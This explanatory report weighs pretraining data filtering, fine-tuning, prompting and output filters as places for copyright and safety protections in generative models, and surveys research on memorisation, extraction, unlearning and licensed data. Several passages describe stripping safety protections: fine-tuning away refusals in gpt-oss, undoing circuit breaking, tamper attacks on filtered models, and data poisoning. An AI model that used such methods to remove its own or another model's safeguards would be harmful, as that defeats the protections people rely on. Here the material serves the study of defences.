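# Which stage of model development should carry copyright and safety protections in generative AI

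## The stages of building a generative model and the problems each can address

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a prompt, which is usually a typed request. Examples of services and models include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for text, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for images. Developers train these models on enormous collections of human work, including books, news articles, photographs and web pages. Much of that work is under copyright, and some of it contains material developers don't want a model to reproduce, such as racist abuse or advice on making weapons. Developers can try to prevent copying and harm by choosing the training data, by training the model further, or by checking prompts and outputs once people are using it. Engineers, legal scholars and policymakers disagree about which of these methods should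 provide most of the protection.

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine what the model produces. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many image generators instead start with random noise and remove it a little at a time, guided by the prompt. They learn to do this in training by restoring captioned pictures to which engineers have added noise. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, describes both processes for legal readers.

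### The four stages

Ohm (2024), in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, an essay for lawyers and policymakers, divides the shaping of a model into pretraining, fine-tuning, prompting and filtering.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive training run, on a very large body of data. It produces a base model, which can write fluently but does not yet hold a conversation. According to Ohm, the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4 would also produce racist speech and instructions for biological weapons. A developer who wants certain material to have no influence on the weights has to act before this run, by data filtering (removing chosen material) or deduplication (removing repeated or nearly repeated passages). Ohm cites an estimate of $5 million in computing for GPT-3 and a figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4, while Lee and colleagues give a general range of six to eight figures, sometimes more.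 These prices are historical, but the expense explains why developers rarely repeat pretraining to correct a mistake and instead wait for the next model. A choice of data, including any errors in it, therefore lasts as long as the model does.

Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights of a pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Engineers then use the second model's scores to train the first to give answers that people prefer. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) also describes Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model evaluates and revises answers against a written list of principles, so developers need far fewer human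 labels.

The cost of fine-tuning varies enormously. In early 2024 OpenAI charged $0.008 per thousand tokens to fine-tune GPT-3.5, so one pass over ten thousand sentences of a hundred tokens each cost $8. Ohm also reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars and many months making GPT-4 behave acceptably. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, estimated that fine-tuning GPT-4o for one set of experiments cost about $300. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so every copy of the fine-tuned model includes the change. But anyone else with the right access can fine-tune the model again, and the low price makes it as easy to pay for removing a protection as for adding one.

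Prompting does not change the model's weights. A user can alter the answer considerably by adding an instruction or a few worked examples to a request, which engineers call in-context learning. This only requires the model to process the extra words, and the effect ends with the session. A system prompt lasts longer because the company running a service attaches the same instructions to every user's request for as long as it chooses. But anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves can change the system prompt or omit it.

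Filters are separate software around the model. An input filter blocks or changes a prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter does the same to an answer before the user sees it. Many filters are themselves machine-learning models, trained on examples that people have labelled as hateful or dangerous, and some services also screen for outputs that closely resemble a training example. Only those who control the system between the user and the model can install a filter. It covers every user and session, but a copy of the weights taken out of the service comes without it. Ohm points out that most people have no way to take GPT-4 out of OpenAI's system, so this weakness matters mainly for models whose weights are released or leaked. Meta at first gave the weights of its Llama model only to people who requested them, but Lee and colleagues recount that the weights soon leaked onto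 the website 4chan.

| Stage | What changes | Who can do it | Cost in 2024, from Ohm (historical) | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the weights, from their starting values | The wealthiest technology companies and countries | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | Yes, in every copy of the model |
| Fine-tuning | The weights of an existing model | Anyone with access to the model, data and some skill | From dollars to millions | Yes, unless further training alters it |
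| Prompting | The text the model receives | Any user; the service operator through a system prompt | Negligible | For one session; longer with a system prompt |
| Filtering | The software around the model | Whoever runs the service | Wide range | While the model stays behind the filter |

Lee and colleagues divide the process more finely, into a "generative-AI supply chain" of eight stages: the creation of works, their conversion into data, the collection and curation of datasets, pretraining, fine-tuning, release or deployment, generation, and alignment (adjusting the model and the system around it to people's needs, including safety and legal compliance). The order is loose because developers revise earlier stages in light of later ones.

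The longer chain adds to Ohm's table by showing that separate parties may handle different stages. The non-profit LAION curated the image datasets on which Stability AI's Stable Diffusion was trained. LMSYS Org fine-tuned Meta's Llama into a chatbot named Vicuna, which it then released. A company may train its base model to avoid infringing outputs and release the weights, but then be unable to stop a stranger from removing that protection through fine-tuning. Choosing a stage therefore also means choosing who must act, and that party may lack the data, money or control the task requires.

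### Three problems

Developers use these stages to address memorised text, infringing output and harmful output, and the first two are easily confused. A model has memorised a piece of training data when its weights encode that piece so that it could be reproduced. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) require that someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the piece. On this definition, memorisation happens during training, whether or not anyone ever asks the model for the text.

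Extraction is the reproduction of memorised training data in a model's output. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the word only when the user wanted the copy and otherwise call it regurgitation, but the usual measurements don't distinguish the two. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy for the gap between memorisation and extraction. Google's database contains complete scans, including the one page in ten that Google never shows the public. The public sees only snippets of the rest.

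Infringement is a legal conclusion that someone used protected expression in a way the law reserves to the copyright owner, without permission and without a defence such as fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying in the US. Extraction alone does not establish infringement. A model might reproduce all of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which Cooper and Grimmelmann give as an example of a public-domain work, without infringing copyright. The copied text might also be licensed or too short for copyright to protect.

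Infringement is also possible without memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce pictures, made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. No such picture existed for the model to memorise, so it combined what it had learned about the character and about bicycle accidents. The likeness to the film character may still matter in copyright as non-literal copying, which means taking protected expression, such as a character or a detailed plot, without repeating the exact words or pixels. A test that looks only for near-exact copies will not flag these pictures.

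A model can produce harmful output without copying anything. Ji and colleagues sort such output into inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and material that helps someone with malicious aims, such as fraud, hacking or building a weapon. A model can give bad medical advice without having memorised any, because it has no built-in way to check whether a likely sentence is true. Unlike a match with a book, harm also depends on context. The same passage of hate speech may be abuse in one answer and evidence in a history lesson in another.

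The stages differ in how well they can address the three problems. Only changing the weights, or the data used to train them, can affect what a model has memorised. A filter can stop memorised text from reaching the user, which may be enough if the complaint is about outputs. It does not address the complaint that the model itself contains a copy, a point on which lawyers disagree. Some copyright owners object to training itself, and Ohm, who favours fine-tuning for most purposes, concedes that later adjustment probably cannot remedy that.

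### How long a match has to be

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words, to count text as extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common form of the test, in which researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the other 50.

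The length of the match is meant to rule out coincidence. A capable model can often complete a common phrase without having memorised any particular source. Each further word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued, so the odds of an accidental match fall steeply with length. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data. The study took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after the training data ended, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. With a 10-token target, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With a 50-token target,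 the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

The longer test finds fewer cases, but those it finds are far more trustworthy. It can still go wrong if the prompt reveals the answer, because a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it whether or not the sentence was in its training data. The match doesn't have to be exact. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) accepts near-verbatim text if it is close enough and long enough that memorisation is overwhelmingly the most plausible explanation.

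To detect copied images, researchers have measured the distance between two pictures pixel by pixel, since images have no tokens to count. In one well-known case, they found that Stable Diffusion, when prompted with the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, reproduced a photograph of her with slightly more grain. A strict pixel test makes such a finding hard to dispute, but it misses many looser copies.

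None of these thresholds has any standing in copyright law. One US court found that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not copyrightable. Fifty tokens is a convention for scientific evidence, so a developer who blocks every 50-token match has not shown that the remaining outputs are lawful.

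### Extraction as a matter of probability

A model may not reproduce a memorised passage every time someone asks for it, because most services choose each token partly at random. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the text before it. If every token in a 50-token passage had a probability of 90%, the whole passage would have a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand tries.

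A single yes-or-no test can therefore mislead. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that the model Pythia 12B failed to reproduce when it always chose the most likely next token. The first 36 tokens were correct, but the model ranked the correct 37th token second, and the output diverged from there. With random sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

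Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring the risk over repeated attempts instead, and the arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that a passage appears in one attempt. The probability that it does not appear is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails to appear in all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a passage has probability p = 0.01 of appearing in any one test, the chance that it appears at least once in n = 100 tests is about 63%, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. With 299 tests, the chance rises to 95%.

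The same formula shows how much a partial protection helps. If fine-tuning cuts p a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds falls to about 1%, but with ten thousand attempts it returns to 63%. A claim that a protection works therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts. Limiting how many requests each user can make helps, although it does not change what the model has memorised.

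A model's probability of generating a memorised passage can be so low that extracting it is practically impossible. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was text with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. A passage that only just counted as memorised in that book has a probability of about 10^-21 per attempt. At a thousand attempts a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to reach a 95% chance of generating it. These calculations assume ordinary random sampling. Someone who controls how the software chooses tokens can sometimes extract text much more easily. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note that passages with odds near one in a thousand often appear almost verbatim in a single deterministic attempt.

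### Four answers

There are four proposals for where to put copyright and safety protections. The first puts them in the data, by removing or licensing material before pretraining, because a model cannot memorise text that was never in its training set. The second puts them in fine-tuning, which Ohm considers the best balance of power, precision and disruption for most problems. The third relies on filters, which act on the actual request and answer and which a company can revise without retraining the model. The fourth spreads the protections over several stages, because every stage lets something through.

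## The case for removing harmful material before training

A model can't reveal what it hasn't learned, so if a developer keeps a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, there is nothing on it for a prompt to extract. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help a bomber much, even if it never refuses a request.

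Supporters also argue that a gap in knowledge is harder to undo than a trained refusal. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse questions about weapons, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can bring it back into the answers. Unlearning, which changes a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, has mostly had the same weakness. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard. They argue that later training usually suppresses the information, keeping it out of normal answers but leaving it in the weights. Filtering aims to keep the information out of the weights, so anyone who wants the model to have it must teach it from scratch.

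### How a filter chooses what to remove

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a powerful model to check one by one. Developers therefore start with a crude test that takes little compute, then check the documents it flags more thoroughly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, describes such a pipeline for text related to biological weapons.

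Filtering begins with a blocklist. The researchers used a language model to pick technical terms out of 15,231 scientific papers on worrying topics. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology, which left 6,178 terms. Ordinary text-matching software searches every document for these terms, and a document with fewer than two goes straight into the training set. About 92% of documents pass this step.

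The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. It scores each document between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain dangerous material.

A developer can then pass the flagged documents to a stronger classifier, though this doesn't always help. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, was the most accurate on a set of AI-written test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. The team instead ran a much smaller model on everything and tried Sonnet as a second step on the documents it flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than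 models trained on unfiltered data, although the filtering was meant to make them do worse. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the AI-written ones, and went back to the small classifier alone.

Finally, the developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, which removed any document with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous, according to the classifier. This removed about 5% of the data for the last phase of pretraining, measured in documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed only 2%. Even the most thorough version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the training compute.

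### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more dangerous documents but also discards more harmless ones. In a hypothetical dataset of a million documents, 5,000 of them dangerous, a low threshold might catch 98% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flag 8% of the harmless ones, while a high threshold might catch 80% and wrongly flag 0.5%.

| | Dangerous, removed | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, removed | Total removed |
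|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 4,900 | 100 | 79,600 | 84,500 |
| High threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,975 | 8,975 |

With the low threshold, 94% of the documents the developer discards are harmless. Dangerous documents are so rare that even a modest error rate on the 995,000 harmless ones produces far more false positives than there are dangerous documents. The high threshold keeps nearly 75,000 more harmless documents but leaves ten times as many dangerous ones in the data as the low threshold does.

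O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. On a test set heavy with biology, their blocklist alone caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labeling errors by deliberately corrupting a filter's labels. When the filter was otherwise accurate, even a small increase in the error rate made it much less effective. They found that a lower threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but the model also lost some general ability.

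### What filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of filtering by training language models of 6.9 billion weights with and without it, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For a third, they used the same blocklist in the main phase, but in the final phase the classifier could override it, so only 4.96% of documents were removed. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

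The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the choices alone. They also ran a version that hides the list of choices and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

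| Test | Unfiltered | Blocklist throughout | Blocklist, then classifier in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, choices shown (chance: 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, choices hidden (chance: 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden. They still scored noticeably above chance when the choices were shown, perhaps by using clues in the wording. Their general ability hardly changed.

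Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models of an undisclosed "medium" size, and filtering cut the score on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. By the same measure, the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment halved the model's advantage over chance. Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that it had little dangerous knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence about the large models that worry people most.

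Public evidence on those large models is scarce. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that such research is too expensive and slow for most academic and non-profit groups. A $476,000 computing contract covered her team's pretraining runs. AI companies could afford much more, she said, but they reveal little about their pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks.

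### How long the gap lasts

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a protection withstands before it fails. To measure it, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as existing protections added after pretraining. One such protection, circuit breaking, fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with weapons, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models. Many organisations fine-tune models for innocent purposes and could remove a protection by accident.

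Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. Their attack used a ready-made collection of papers from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and material on real weapons would be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore makes the knowledge harder to restore, but how much harder depends on what text the attacker can find to train on.

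The protection fails much sooner if someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the methods withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

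This weakness is most serious for AI agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model, so the model adds little. This reply is more reassuring when the page is easy to follow than when the user needs the model to explain it or combine it with other pages.

### Removing words, or parts of the network

Dangerous information often makes up a few sentences of an otherwise harmless document. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the harmless text or keep the dangerous sentences. Models can learn from very small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training data.

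Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights and were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens. In one version, the model still processed those tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced them with a blank marker.

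The researchers then worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered models on medical text. It would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the largest model with blanked-out tokens, and about 1/30 of that used with document filtering. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. Filtering held back larger models more, but they also needed less text to recover, as a share of their original training.

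Other researchers let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network that they can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used this approach to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it further. Their method reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject, and text labelled as covering that subject changes only those weights. The software switches the reserved weights off for some of the clearly safe text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

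This method handles missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, they also absorb most of the unlabelled text on it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the material to remove and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

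In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than models trained on filtered data, although its training required 5% or 6% more computation. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 50 steps for a model treated with RMU.

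Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model with a separate removable module for each dual-use subject. One training run with four modules produces a model with 16 configurations, so a company could give a vetted laboratory the virology module and withhold it from the public. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each configuration. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. But the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what someone could do with them. Anthropic had not used the method in any Claude model.

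### Why the case is strongest for open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model. Output filters don't come with the download and the developer cannot recall copies, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Refusal training also changes the weights, but its effects are easy to remove.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, against a simulated attacker before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

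On almost all of OpenAI's internal tests, the modified gpt-oss model did no better than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's service. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model did not reach that level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

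OpenAI could therefore justify the release by pointing to the model's limited abilities, even in an attacker's hands. This justification did not rely on the trained refusals, which the company had just shown were easy to overcome. But it gets weaker as models improve, and Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues. A developer who still wanted to release such a model would need some way to keep particular abilities out of it, and filtering the training data is the most developed candidate.

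Filtering had little visible benefit in gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that it "did not lead to easy wins". OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which the company had not made those cuts.

The comparison is loose because the two models may differ in many other ways. Halving the material on a subject is also very different from removing it, since the remaining half may teach most of the same facts. The result is therefore only weak evidence against thorough filtering, but it does mean that a developer's claim to have filtered its data is poor evidence of safety unless the developer also reports what the filter achieved. *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, O'Brien, has written on the forum LessWrong that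 filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. He worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

### Objections

Filtering for dangerous biology mostly removes ordinary biology. A random sample of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics". Much of this knowledge is dual-use. Virology, for instance, can help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen. A capable model may be able to work out what a narrow filter removed from the chemistry and biology that remain, while a broad filter gives doctors and scientists a worse tool. Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

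The experiments found little damage to general ability, but they relied mainly on exam questions and text prediction, which might not reveal whether the model had become less useful to a working virologist. A company that runs its model as a service can avoid much of this loss by keeping the knowledge in the model and controlling who may use it, an option that the developer of an open-weight model does not have.

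Classifiers also make mistakes, and those mistakes may matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of malicious text in training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant however large the model is. If ordinary dangerous text works the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found instead that filtering became more effective as models grew, but only up to 1.8 billion weights. They acknowledge that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Only tests on much larger models can show whether this happens.

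Removing too much text is easier to correct than removing too little. The developer can train the finished model on the missing text, which Rathi and Radford found reasonably efficient, though Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that late training may not teach a subject as well as pretraining does. If harmful text got through the filter, the developer has to repeat pretraining or fall back on the suppression that filtering was meant to avoid. After an open-weight release, even a new pretraining run would not affect the copies people already have. Developers therefore have a good reason to remove too much rather than too little, but doing so loses more useful knowledge.

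Finally, some harms don't depend on rare knowledge. A model needs only common words and a hostile tone to insult someone, and it can pick these up from novels, arguments and news reports. Helping with a weapon, by contrast, requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this difference on two models with 1.7 billion weights each. Another team had trained them, one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with some kinds of prompt. The models were small, and researchers still dispute whether some exposure to bad text makes a model easier to steer away from it. But the result fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filtering can keep specialised facts out of a model, whereas abuse and willingness to help with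 harmful requests are forms of conduct that developers have to address in other ways.

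## The case for removing or licensing copyrighted works before training

A model cannot memorise what was never in its training data, so the technical argument for filtering applies to copyrighted novels as well as to information about weapons. Copyright adds a legal argument that has no real counterpart in safety. Copying a book into a training set may itself be unlawful, even if the finished model never reproduces any of the text, whereas knowledge about pathogens does no harm until someone uses it.

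### Whether a later fix can cure unlawful copying

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the full legal argument that liability depends on how the developer obtained and copied the works, as well as on the model's responses. They apply this even to a model whose unlearning or filtering works so well that it responds to every prompt exactly as if the developer had retrained it without the disputed works. Engineers often assume that such a model complies with the law.

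A developer copies a book when it downloads the book to a server and again when it loads the book into memory for training. If those copies infringe, the infringement is complete as soon as the developer makes them. Later deleting the files or filtering the outputs may reduce the damages, but the owner can still sue over the original copying.

The second part of the argument is that the weights themselves may be copies. US law defines a copy as a stable object from which someone can perceive the work, with a machine's help if necessary. Weights are stable files, and if someone can extract a book from them, a filter on the company's website doesn't change what the files contain. This point is weaker than the first because it applies only to works the model has memorised, and because unlearning, if it were as perfect as Utsunomiya and colleagues assume, would leave nothing for a prompt to extract.

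Contracts can forbid uses that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a consumer-only licence against someone who had copied telephone listings for resale, although copyright did not protect the listings. A developer who trains a commercial model on research-only data could lose a contract claim in the same way, even with a good fair use defence.

The copyright argument assumes that unlicensed training infringes. Utsunomiya and colleagues start from this premise but acknowledge that the law is unsettled. Their opponents compare training to Google Books, where a US court excused the copying because it produced a search index. Utsunomiya and colleagues answer that the index sent readers to the books, whereas a generative model competes with the works it was trained on. If courts side with the developers, only the contract claims remain. But if courts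 rule that unlicensed training infringes, a developer who relied on filters added after training will already have infringed.

### Opt-outs and blocklists

The least demanding approach is to leave out websites whose owners object. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists what crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not collect. Since mid-2023 a rapidly growing number of owners have used it to opt out of collection by AI companies, and under EU rules developers are expected to respect such opt-outs. A developer can also draw up its own list of sites to exclude, whether or not their owners have objected.

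Training sets often combine crawls from many years, and developers usually apply only the opt-outs that were in force when the crawler visited. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two open Swiss language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose developers also applied later opt-outs to older crawls. In January 2025, they checked the robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest sites and removed the blocked content from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

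The developers kept text from any site that had no robots.txt file available. But most web text is under copyright whether or not its owner has blocked a crawler, and a blogger who has never heard of robots.txt has not agreed to let developers use their work. Honouring opt-outs therefore still leaves much unlicensed work in the training data. Utsunomiya and colleagues would reverse the default, so that developers could not use any content without a clear signal of permission.

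### Deduplication

Deduplication reduces memorisation, but it leaves one copy of each work in the data, so it does not address the legal objection. In 2022, research teams led by Katherine Lee and Nikhil Kandpal recommended it because models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. A rule like this catches the same article under two different headers but misses a chapter quoted inside a longer document that is otherwise new.

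It is hard to tell whether an ordinary model memorised a passage because the passage was repeated or because it was easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated these causes by experiment. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed any matching documents already in the data so that the counts would be accurate.

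The models memorised text more when it was repeated more often, and the larger models needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion, which the researchers call dilution. The number of copies needed to detect memorisation depended on the test. The 8-billion-weight model trained on less data gave measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages it had seen four times, but a test of exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies.

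Popular and obscure books fared about equally when the researchers inserted them equally often. This suggests that a bestseller is at risk mainly because the web contains so many copies of it. Dilution works if the number of copies stays fixed as the dataset grows, but a developer who collects more of the web will also collect more quotations and pirated copies of a famous novel.

Memorisation also depended on when a passage appeared in training. A model with 1 billion weights did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more than usual when they appeared only in the last quarter. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive text early. Apertus provides weak evidence against this advice. Among its most strongly memorised test passages, those from the first 9 trillion tokens of training were memorised more strongly than those from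 the next 3 trillion, although the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

### Licensed and public-domain text

A stricter developer can train only on works that are out of copyright or suitably licensed. Kandpal and colleagues collected about eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use. The collection includes research papers, patents, computer code, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, books published before 1929 and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

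Cleaning and deduplication reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. The researchers wanted to train on a trillion tokens, so they used many of the better sources six times. For a second model, trained on two trillion, they ran through the whole mixture twice, and some sources appeared up to 16 times.

That much repetition encourages the memorisation that deduplication is meant to prevent. Memorisation matters less when the licence permits copying, but many open licences require the user to credit the author. Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's output to the training examples behind it is still a research problem. A model could therefore reproduce a licensed article without the required credit.

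### Training that skips some tokens

Developers can also keep a work in the data and change how the model learns from it. In ordinary training, the software measures the model's error, or loss, on every token and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

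P is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if xᵢ counts and 0 if the software skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count.

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The keeper painted his door green every spring", and the software skips "green". The model still receives the word as input when learning to predict "every", but it is never trained to predict "green" in that sentence. When it later generates the sentence, it has to predict the colour from general patterns in how doors are described. If it produces "red", the output departs from the original, and the text that follows may differ further.

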